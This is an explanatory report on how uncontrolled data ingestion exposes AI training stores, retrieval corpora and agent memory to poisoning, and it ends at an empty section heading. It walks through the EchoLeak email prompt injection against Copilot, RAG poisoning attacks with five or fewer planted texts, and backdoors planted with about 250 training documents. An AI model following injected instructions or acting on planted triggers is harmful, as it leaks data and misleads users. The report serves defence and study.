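# Uncontrolled data ingestion into AI training and retrieval stores: gateways, source trust and content review

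## How data reaches a model: training stores, retrieval corpora and live search

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. What it writes depends on the training data its developer built it from and on the text that the software around it supplies with each question, such as company documents, search results and notes from earlier conversations. Ingestion means taking data from a source into a store that a model will learn from or a system will search for answers. Organisations ingest far more than their staff could read, and much of it comes from strangers, such as website owners, wiki contributors or customers who attach files to a support ticket. Anyone who can add or change text that a system will later ingest has write access to that system, even if nobody meant to grant it.

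Text can reach a model's answer through training, through a collection of documents indexed beforehand, or through a web search that runs while the user waits. For example, a coffee machine's manual tells owners to descale the machine every three months. The manufacturer publishes the manual as a web page, a fan site hosts a copy, and the support department keeps the original file. The descaling instruction can reach an answer by any of the three routes, which differ in who can change it on the way and in what anyone can do about it afterwards.

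### Training

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Developers run their own crawlers and also use the archives that the foundation Common Crawl publishes about once a month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages.

No crawler can fetch the whole web, so its operators need a rule for choosing among hosts (individual sites). Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how closely links connect a host to all the others. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested whether this rule favours pages that are useful for training and found that it does not. Across 5.7 million hosts, the share of a host's pages that the crawler fetched had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the share of those pages that passed a quality filter. "Quality" here means only a classifier's estimate of how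 useful a page will be for training. A well-linked fan site's copy of the manual can therefore enter the archive without anyone having checked that its descaling interval is correct.

A developer then turns the archive into a training store, the collection from which the model will learn. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly published training data, describes how. Software extracts the text from each page, discards spam and pages without English text, and removes duplicates, which together cut 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The treatment of duplicates matters most for the manual, because when several pages are nearly identical, the Olmo pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If the fan site changes "three months" to "a year", and the crawler visits it after the manufacturer's site, the pipeline may keep the fan site's version. The developers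 also repeat the pages that a classifier rates highest. In one illustration from the report, the top 5% of pages enter the training data seven times and the bottom 40% are left out.

During training, a program runs through this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the descaling sentence has slightly influenced a great many weights, but its influence is mixed with that of every other text about coffee machines, so the model has no separate entry for it that the developer could delete. Removing the manual from the training store prevents the next model from learning from it but doesn't change the finished model.

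Developers also train models on datasets that other people have compiled. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. The developers assembled the data from four public sources, relied on the filtering that the makers of those datasets had already done, and added little of their own. Anyone who got a page past the original filters could therefore get text into the training data of this model and any other built from the same datasets.

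Commercial developers train models on more than web pages. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, work by vendors, text generated by earlier models, and conversations in products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired. A customer who pastes a doctored copy of the manual into a chat may therefore be adding it to a training store.

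A changed sentence reaches users only when a developer releases a model that learned from it, which can happen quickly. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on the EU market on 3 September 2026 with some data from as late as 6 August, although its own crawl had ended around May. Anthropic's crawl for Opus 5 ran into July 2026, and the model came out on 23 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives June as the model's knowledge cutoff. Open models can lag further. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), published in April, describes a model trained on Common Crawl pages up to the previous October. One training store can also hold text of very different ages. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, which lacked more than two and a half years of editors' corrections.

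### Retrieval-augmented generation

The support department wants a chatbot that answers from the current manual, but training a model for each new edition would be slow and expensive. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software instead looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents it searches form the retrieval corpus. In *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the technique to work by Facebook researchers in 2020.

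Preparation starts with chunking, or cutting each document into passages. Mu and colleagues explain that chunks that are too large bury their main point in other material, while chunks that are too small split a thought. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to the company's document search service, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. With these settings, an 8,000-token manual becomes 19 chunks, and any sentence not near the beginning or end appears in two of them.

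Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The makers of such a model train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The default in OpenAI's *file search* is 256 numbers per chunk. When a question comes in, the same model converts it too, and the software compares the question's vector with those in the index. A common yardstick is cosine similarity:

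cosine(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The following example uses invented vectors of two numbers each. Suppose a user asks how often to descale the machine, and the question's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. The corpus holds two chunks of the manual and a post by a member of the public from the customer forum, which the department also indexes.

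| Text in the corpus | Vector | q · c | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, descaling chapter | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| Manual, warranty terms | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.00 |
| Forum post: "descale once a year" | (6, 8) | 18 + 32 = 50 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 1.00 |

The software returns the k chunks with the highest scores, which is called top-k retrieval. With k = 2, it adds the forum post and the descaling chapter to the prompt, the text the model receives, and leaves out the warranty terms. The post ranks first because it closely matches the subject of the question. Its score does not reflect who wrote the post or whether the advice is right.

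Scores from a real embedding model show why developers accept this. OpenAI gives the example question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65% despite sharing no words with the question, while a remark about eating a delicious moon cake shares several and scores 28%. OpenAI's search returns up to ten results by default. Its file search tool runs a keyword search alongside the vector search, then reranks the candidates by relevance to the question. These steps make the retrieved passages more relevant but don't assess the author's credibility.

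An edit to a document in the corpus takes effect as soon as the software has indexed the new version, without retraining the model. Content can also be removed, because each chunk is a separate record, but it must be deleted from the index. In Google's File Search service, the uploaded file is deleted after 48 hours, but the chunks and vectors made from it remain until someone deletes them or Google retires the embedding model. Deleting only the original file therefore doesn't change a chatbot's answers. OpenAI warns that searches may still return content from a removed file for a short period.

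### Live retrieval and agent memory

In live retrieval, an agent finds text through a search engine rather than in a corpus. An agent is a model that software allows to take actions such as running searches. It turns the user's question into a query, and the search engine returns snippets, the few lines shown under each result. The agent may answer from those or open some of the pages, whose text is then added to the prompt. The search engine's ranking selects among the manufacturer's page, the fan site and the forum, as top-k retrieval does in RAG. The organisation that runs the agent has no chance to review the text before it reaches the model.

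Developers use live retrieval to make up for the age of the training data. On his weblog, Simon Willison reproduces part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before a conversation. The passage includes a short notice about events after the training data ends, because the model's weights contain nothing about them, and tells the model to check for newer information when it can search. A web page can therefore influence an answer within hours of being published.

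The same page can also contain text meant for the model. Some site owners publish a guide for language models in a file called llms.txt. Common Crawl examined 584,107 of these files from its July 2026 archive and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the hope that a model will follow them as if they came from its user. That rate is low, but it covers only one kind of file.

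Agents can also retrieve information from memory, which Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, defines as the ability to persist, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. In a common design, the agent writes a record after a task, and the software stores and indexes it, then retrieves it for a later question, much as in RAG. Agent memory is in effect a retrieval corpus that the system writes for itself. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, covers systems that specify how memory is written, updated and forgotten as well as how it is retrieved.

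Text that an agent saves to memory remains available after the search that found it. Suppose the agent finds the fan site's altered manual during a search and saves the note "descale once a year". Next month it retrieves the note and answers without opening any web page. By then the fan site may have corrected its copy or gone offline, and unless the note includes the page's address, there is no way to tell where the advice came from. The fan site's owner has now contributed text to one of the system's stores without ever having an account on the system.

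### Who may read and who may write

Two properties from computer security help classify what can go wrong on these routes. Integrity means that no one has changed data without authority, and confidentiality means that people cannot learn what they have no right to know. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies both to RAG. An attack on integrity makes the system retrieve, state or act on content the attacker chose, while an attack on confidentiality extracts or infers protected content. The survey adds a third property, availability, which an attacker damages by making the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions.

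The coffee machine's manual doesn't need confidentiality, since the manufacturer wants everyone to read it, but its integrity matters to every owner. A salary spreadsheet needs both. Read controls protect confidentiality by limiting which documents the software may retrieve for a given user, and most organisations already have something of the kind in their file permissions. Write controls protect integrity by limiting whose text can enter the corpus.

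People can easily mistake good control over who reads a corpus for control over who adds to it. Suppose the support chatbot respects every file permission, but any customer can add to the corpus by posting on the forum. The chatbot could then give everyone the wrong descaling interval without showing anyone a document they should not see. Read permissions limit the spread of a bad document if, for example, only the finance team can open it, because it then affects only answers to that team. They offer no protection when everyone is supposed to use the document.

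Research has focused much more on attacks that plant content in a store than on controls that would stop that content from entering. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks by the first point at which the attacker acts. In 42 of them, the attacker plants content in documents or memory before any retrieval takes place. Of 56 papers on defences, only four focus mainly on the integrity, provenance or repair of the corpus. Each paper is counted once, under its main mechanism, so some of the other defences will also help protect the corpus. The tally covers published research, not the defences companies have installed.

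The table sets the routes side by side, with agent memory in a row of its own because its author is the system itself.

| Route | Who can write | How soon text takes effect | How it can be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Owners and editors of crawled pages; makers of datasets; data vendors; users whose chats the developer trains on | At the release of the next model, from a few weeks to years after collection | From the training store, before the next run; a finished model has no entry to delete |
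| RAG | Anyone who can add or edit a document that the software indexes | As soon as indexing finishes | By deleting the chunks and vectors; deleting the original file may not be enough |
| Live retrieval | Anyone whose page the search engine returns | At the next search that returns the page | The organisation can block the site; only the publisher can change the page |
| Agent memory | The agent, drawing on what users, documents and web pages have told it | At the next question that retrieves the note | By deleting the note and anything the agent derived from it |

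## What makes ingestion uncontrolled

The coffee machine's support chatbot may give wrong advice because a stranger posted it on the forum, because an employee uploaded the wrong file, or because the manufacturer changed the manual and nobody updated the index. In each case the fault lies in how the organisation lets data in and keeps track of it. Ingestion from a source is uncontrolled if at least one of these is missing:

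- an entry for the source on a complete list of everything that feeds the store
- a check of each item before the store admits it
- a source owner, meaning a named person or team that answers for the source and can suspend it
- a record that lets staff trace an item and withdraw it, along with everything the software has made from it

These conditions concern the ingestion process, so a store can meet all four and still hold mistakes, though its staff have a fair chance of finding and removing them. A store that meets none may happen to hold only correct documents.

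### Why one gap is enough

Suppose the support department checks documents, names owners and keeps records, but has no complete list of sources. An employee connects the customer forum to the index without telling anyone, to cover questions the manual doesn't answer. The department's safeguards apply only to the sources it knows about, so every forum post bypasses them. In *RAG security*, the security consultant Schneider (2026) describes teams that spend hours validating what users type, then approve the ingestion pipeline without scrutiny because it is "all internal data". This is one consultant's impression, but it shows how a source can be overlooked even when nobody hides it.

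If the check is missing, the first person to notice an error may be a customer who has already followed the advice. An owner and a good record help the department clean up only after that, and cleaning the training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, therefore tells organisations to look for malicious and inaccurate material before ingestion and not to store anything suspicious. It advises organisations that lack the resources for these checks not to use web-crawled datasets until some form of trust infrastructure exists.

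A check compares a document with what is true on the day it arrives. When the manufacturer later changes the descaling interval, someone has to notice, know that the old figure is in the index, and have the authority to remove it. If the document has no owner, an employee who spots the problem has nobody to report it to. A log may show who uploaded the file three years ago, but that person has no duty to keep it current.

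The missing record becomes a problem when someone discovers a fault. *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide from the research organisation RAND, uses IBM's definition of provenance as a historical record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. If the department learns that the fan site has been altering its copy of the manual since March, the owner can suspend the site that afternoon. But without a provenance record, nobody can tell which chunks came from the site or which of the agent's saved notes are based on those chunks. The department must either rebuild the index or keep using it without knowing whether it contains altered text.

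### Neighbouring problems

Uncontrolled ingestion is a weakness that makes poisoning attacks easier, but either can occur without the other. A technical writer authorised to edit the manual could falsify it in a well-run store, and an uncontrolled store may fill up with honest errors. NSA warns that third-party data can be inaccurate through malice or by accident, so an organisation that looks only for attackers will leave accidental errors in place.

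Prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted text as an instruction. The forum post that recommends descaling once a year contains no instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it, and a model that never followed planted commands could still repeat it. Prompt injection also doesn't require a store, since an agent can encounter it on a page it opens during a live search.

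Data drift occurs when the inputs to a working system come to differ statistically from its training data. The speed of change is an unreliable way to distinguish drift from poisoning, although NSA suggests that gradual change points to drift and abrupt change to an attacker. The same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres in an upstream data feed as a cause of drift, and such a switch is abrupt. An attacker who alters a single sentence about descaling may not change any statistic that the organisation monitors.

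Many companies already label their files by confidentiality. Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistant gives an example set of labels: Highly Confidential, Confidential, Internal, Public and Personal. Administrators can use them to stop the assistant from processing every Highly Confidential file, for example. But even correct labels don't show which files are accurate. A Highly Confidential draft of the manual's next edition may contain a typing error in the descaling interval, even though the published manual, labelled Public, is correct.

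### Three hard cases

**An outdated policy.** The manufacturer has cut its return period from 30 days to 14. Both versions of the policy are in the index, and the chatbot quotes whichever chunk scores higher. No attacker or outsider was involved, and the old policy passed its check because it was correct at the time. Ingestion was uncontrolled if nobody was responsible for withdrawing the old version, because the source then had no effective owner. If an owner was responsible but forgot, the organisation had a control that failed. The distinction matters because customers get the same wrong answer in both cases, but a missing owner has to be appointed, while a forgetful one needs a better reminder.

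Vetting a supplier does not protect against later changes to its data. A company may buy product manuals from a supplier it has examined carefully, and a year later an intruder may alter the supplier's files. Data can also change without a break-in. Some training datasets consist of links to web content, and when a linked domain expires, whoever buys it controls what later users of the dataset download from it. The NSA estimates that an effective attack of this kind can cost as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M.

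An attacker may break into a data supplier and alter the files it delivers. If a company vetted the supplier but did not check each item, its ingestion was uncontrolled from the start, even while the deliveries were still sound. If a company inspects every delivery and still misses the altered files, its ingestion was controlled, although the attack succeeded. That company can at least withdraw everything that arrived after the break-in.

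Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using text it retrieves from their mailbox, files and chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone who has an employee's address can add an email to what it searches. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this to steal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the outsider first sends an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal files and the model follows the instructions. Internal data then leaves the organisation without the employee clicking on anything.

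INCIBE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. According to the timeline in the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

Ravia calls the mechanism an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. A failure of integrity therefore led to a breach of confidentiality. The attacker had no permission to read any files, but Copilot had the employee's permissions, and the attacker could exploit them just by writing to the mailbox.

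EchoLeak is a hard case for the definition because some controls were in place. Microsoft knew that Copilot searched mailboxes, and it had a classifier to catch prompt injections, but the researchers' email got past it. Customers had no way to suspend the source, and Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Employees can't answer for what strangers send them. Ingestion was therefore uncontrolled under the third condition.

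Microsoft has since begun to offer such a switch. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule, in preview since July 2026 and due for general release in late January 2027, that keeps email from outside domains out of Copilot's answers, including email already in the mailbox. According to Microsoft's notice to customers, the exclusion applies only when an administrator enables it. Copilot can then no longer use email from suppliers and partners. The rule also treats messages from a company's sister organisations as external if those organisations have separate Microsoft accounts.

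A second measure filters messages by their content. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Microsoft's mail filter now quarantines suspected injections before they reach the mailbox, for customers with the right licence. This lets useful outside email through, but the filter can miss an attack, as the earlier classifier did. Because the domain rule doesn't depend on detecting attacks, it also discards harmless messages.

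Google's corporate assistant had the same weakness. Attackers could plant instructions in content that the assistant retrieved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google responded by changing how the assistant worked with its retrieval and indexing systems.

### The weakest-source argument

Most of what Copilot searched was internal and well protected, but one open mailbox was enough to expose it. Models give weight to their training data and to the content that software supplies to them. Stores of this material usually don't preserve the distinction between sources, so the integrity of the whole store depends on its least protected source.

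The conclusion is easiest to see by counting people. Let W(s) be the set of people who can write to source s. If nothing after ingestion distinguishes one source from another, the people who can influence an answer are

W(manual) ∪ W(wiki) ∪ W(forum)

that is, everyone who can write to any of the three. Say five technical writers can edit the manual, 200 employees can edit an internal wiki, and anyone can post on the forum. The union is then "anyone". Cutting the number of technical writers from five to two changes nothing, whereas removing the forum shrinks the union to the company's own staff.

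**Models give weight to what they are shown.** This is expected in retrieval, since, as Microsoft (2025) points out, text is included in a model's input because it may influence the output. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested whether two models, Gemma and Qwen, also give weight to text that deserves none. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question, a hint from a predictor, and a statement of how often that predictor was right. At 25%, the rate of pure guessing, the hint was worthless, and at 0% it should have counted against the option it named. Both models shifted substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases. They also shifted more at a stated 1% than at 5%, so a failure to discount bad advice enough does not fully explain the results.

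Because of how training works, a single document normally has very little influence on the model, although an attack may need only a handful of documents.

**Stores drop the distinction between sources.** In the first section's example, a forum post outranked the manual because the score measured only similarity. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this as standard practice and tested a simple remedy, which is to multiply each similarity score by a weight for the type of source. With their weights of 0.70 for an organisation's report and 0.40 for user-generated content, the example comes out like this:

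| Text in the corpus | Similarity | Weight | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, descaling chapter | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Forum post: "descale once a year" | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Manual, warranty terms | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The manual now comes first, but a system that retrieves two passages will still give the forum post to the model, because nothing else in the corpus is about descaling. The gain in the experiment was also modest. Among 120 health documents, ten of them deliberately false, the weights cut the average share of false documents in the top five results from 0.32 to 0.28, though the share rose on two of the ten queries. With so few queries, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also note that an attacker who can label a false document as peer-reviewed escapes the penalty.

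Developers can therefore change the habit that the premise describes. Microsoft's new rule works because the software kept the sender's domain that arrives with each email. Some systems also mark external text before passing it to the model. Microsoft's technique, Spotlighting, adds delimiters or other signals so that the model can distinguish a document from the user's request. This helps against planted instructions, but it marks both the manual and the forum post simply as external text.

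Keeping the author's name beside each passage may not be enough, because models' preferences for some sources over others can be fragile. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, with each table attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, although the second copy added no evidence. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

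These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway. Still, repetition is common in real corpora, because overlapping chunks put most sentences of a long document into the index twice and websites copy one another.

Models find it harder to tell real outlets apart than invented agencies and users. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news site gave a different figure and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. They responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though weakly to both. Instructions such as rating the site first brought some improvement. The newer and larger models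 tested did no better at weighing sources, though the newest, GPT-5, is now well behind the best models. Together with the result from Schuster and colleagues, this suggests that models recognise broad kinds of source but have much more trouble ranking sources of the same kind.

Another possibility is to have a model judge the content itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which one participant backed a dissenting estimate with mathematically impossible statistics. All six models could identify the most obvious of these errors when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion, the impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

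Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts produce blanket scepticism, but some of their results are more encouraging. Their measure runs from 0, where the model follows the other participants, to 1, where it follows the dissenter. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to verify the statistics lowered the influence of impossible figures by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same instruction lowered the influence of valid figures slightly more than that of impossible ones.

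A suspicious model can also doubt correct information. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), when official-sounding documents conflicted with what Claude Sonnet treated as true, it failed to report about a third of them as written. When it reasoned step by step, it also doubted correct but counterintuitive claims. Such a model might resist the altered descaling interval, but it might equally resist a genuine change to the manual.

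Reliability labels supplied from outside the model help. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that labeling search results as having low reliability made all six tested models less likely to adopt them, but adoption stayed high. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, adopted about two-thirds or more of the results regardless of their label. Someone also has to decide which results deserve the label, and a model can't do that from a passage if the store has discarded the record of where it came from.

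A weak source can affect an answer only if the system retrieves something from it, so the union should cover only the sources that can supply a passage for the question at hand. The coffee forum, for example, will rarely influence an answer about salaries. But this offers little protection if an attacker can choose the question and write a post to match it.

A system can also require multiple sources to agree before it accepts data. NSA recommends this for web-crawled data, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker then has to control many sources rather than just the weakest one. The safeguard fails if the sources copy one another, because ten fan sites with the same altered manual are effectively one source.

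The argument holds within those limits, but admitting only well-protected sources would leave some questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated corpus, but no such corpus covers every question. The open web has something on almost everything, though its quality is uneven. The forum may be the only place where anyone has explained how to free a jammed water tank, which is presumably why the support department indexed it.

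## Why a few documents can be enough

A handful of false posts on the forum can affect the chatbot's answers even if it searches millions of passages, because the retrieval system gives the model only the few that best match the question. Training can also tie a behaviour to a phrase that almost no other document contains. In both cases, a planted document competes mainly with other documents about the same thing, and there may be few of those.

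### Five texts for one question

A planted text changes an answer only if the search selects it for the question and the model then gives the attacker's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). A forum question about how often to descale the machine meets the retrieval condition but gives the model no wrong interval to repeat. A post with the words "once a year is plenty" but no mention of descaling contains the wrong interval, but the search will probably miss it.

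The researchers tested attacks that meet both conditions on three public sets of questions, each with its own corpus of Wikipedia or web text. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five short texts supporting that answer to the corpus. The simulated attacker could not read the corpus or query the system. The search returned five texts per question, and an attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the chosen wrong answer.

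| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Five texts as a share of the corpus | Planted texts among the five retrieved (average) | Success rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.0002% | 4.8 | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.0001% | 5.0 | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% | 4.5 | 89–96% |

Two fractions explain the result for Natural Questions:

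share of the corpus = 5 / 2,681,473 ≈ 0.0002%

share of what the model reads, if the search selects all five = 5 / 5 = 100%

The answer depends on the second fraction, and the size of the corpus affects only the first. When Zou and colleagues tested the same questions on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, almost eight times as large as the original, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 95%.

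They also planted texts designed to meet only one condition. On Natural Questions, texts that only matched the question filled nearly every place in the results but produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Texts that only stated the false answer took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, such texts took almost every place and always succeeded, probably because a text that states a false answer usually names the subject. Someone who writes a false post about descaling may meet the retrieval condition without trying.

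Correct text on the same subject offers some protection. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) expanded several corpora so that searches returned more passages with correct information, and attacks became much less successful. A few more good pages about descaling might therefore protect the descaling answer, even though a million more about toasters would not.

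Even one planted text can be enough. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. Their attack succeeded on 48% of the Natural Questions items with one planted text and on 84% with three. Later attacks use only one text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a single-text attack outperformed earlier attacks on several datasets. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests another on eight models and argues that an attacker may be able to edit one public paragraph but not many coordinated documents.

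A system can retrieve more passages to dilute the planted ones, but this helps only partly unless the system also takes a vote across the passages. With 50 passages, at most five of them planted, the original attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *TRIS* with 50 passages and a different model, GPT-3.5, and measured success rates of 87% on HotpotQA, 67% on Natural Questions and 64% on MS-MARCO. How much the extra passages protect a system evidently depends heavily on the rest of that system.

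The search method also affects how often attacks succeed, so success rates above 90% don't hold for every retrieval system. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks with texts tuned to a particular vector search. They succeeded 38% of the time against vector search alone and never when the system combined it with keyword search. Attackers who tuned their texts to both methods succeeded in 20–44% of cases. In a smaller test on a different corpus, every attack failed under all the search methods.

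Zou and colleagues assumed the attacker has write access and added the texts to the corpus themselves, so their success rates don't include the difficulty of getting five texts into a company's index. The attacker also has to anticipate the question, though not its exact wording. When the researchers had a model rephrase the questions, success fell only to between 79% and 93%. Their automatic scoring slightly overstated success. With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, it counted 97% of the attacks as successful, while human readers counted 92%, partly because some answers placed the false claim "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures may not hold for current models.

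### 250 documents for one behaviour

A model learns from its whole training store rather than from five texts picked out by a search, so researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the store, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below. Under that assumption, attacks would become less practical as training stores grew.

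A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption with a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the trigger was a rare string of characters and the behaviour was producing gibberish. Each planted document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

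The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They gave each about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and runs that halved or doubled the clean data for the two smaller sizes.

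The researchers measured the attack's effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher the harder a text is for a language model to predict, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

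600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training tokens

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training tokens

The attack on the largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If its success had depended on their share of the training data, it would have needed about 5,400 to match the smallest model's share.

Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language at similar rates, whatever the percentage. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of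 updates on poisoned data, which would explain why the examples work better when spread across batches.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They fitted an equation to the results, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

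success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this equation, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034%) to reach a success rate of 80%. The researchers warn that other equations would fit almost as well, so this one should not be used far outside the range they tested.

One plausible explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger. The model could learn from any number of pages about coffee machines without seeing ordinary text follow the trigger. It can learn what comes next only from the planted documents, much as the planted texts could be the only ones the retrieval system gave the model.

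The experiment did not test false facts that many other pages contradict, so the 250 figure may not apply to them. For example, the manufacturer's page and every accurate copy of it contradict a page with the wrong descaling interval, so 250 altered copies might have more or less effect than 250 documents containing a unique trigger.

For damage to a model's general quality, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training data raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law:

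relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. With C and a fixed, a smaller share does less damage. The researchers poisoned larger shares of the data than backdoor studies do. An attacker therefore needs far more text to make a model worse at everything than to give it a single hidden behaviour.

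### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data does not always weaken an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction in response to prompts that did not mention Michael. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

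Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't separate the name from the task, because every example contains both. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so training can tie the German answers to the name. This contrast requires similar clean data; unrelated instructions don't produce the effect on their own.

The number of poisoned examples still matters. In a related test with the model Gemma, 600 poisoned examples among about 20,000 clean ones produced the unwanted behaviour in 77% of answers, compared with 7.7% for 100 poisoned examples and the same total. Checking data in batches can miss the poisoning, because a reviewer who reads the German model's lists sees only numbers, and a developer who trains a test model on that batch alone sees nothing wrong.

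### More harmful behaviour and later training

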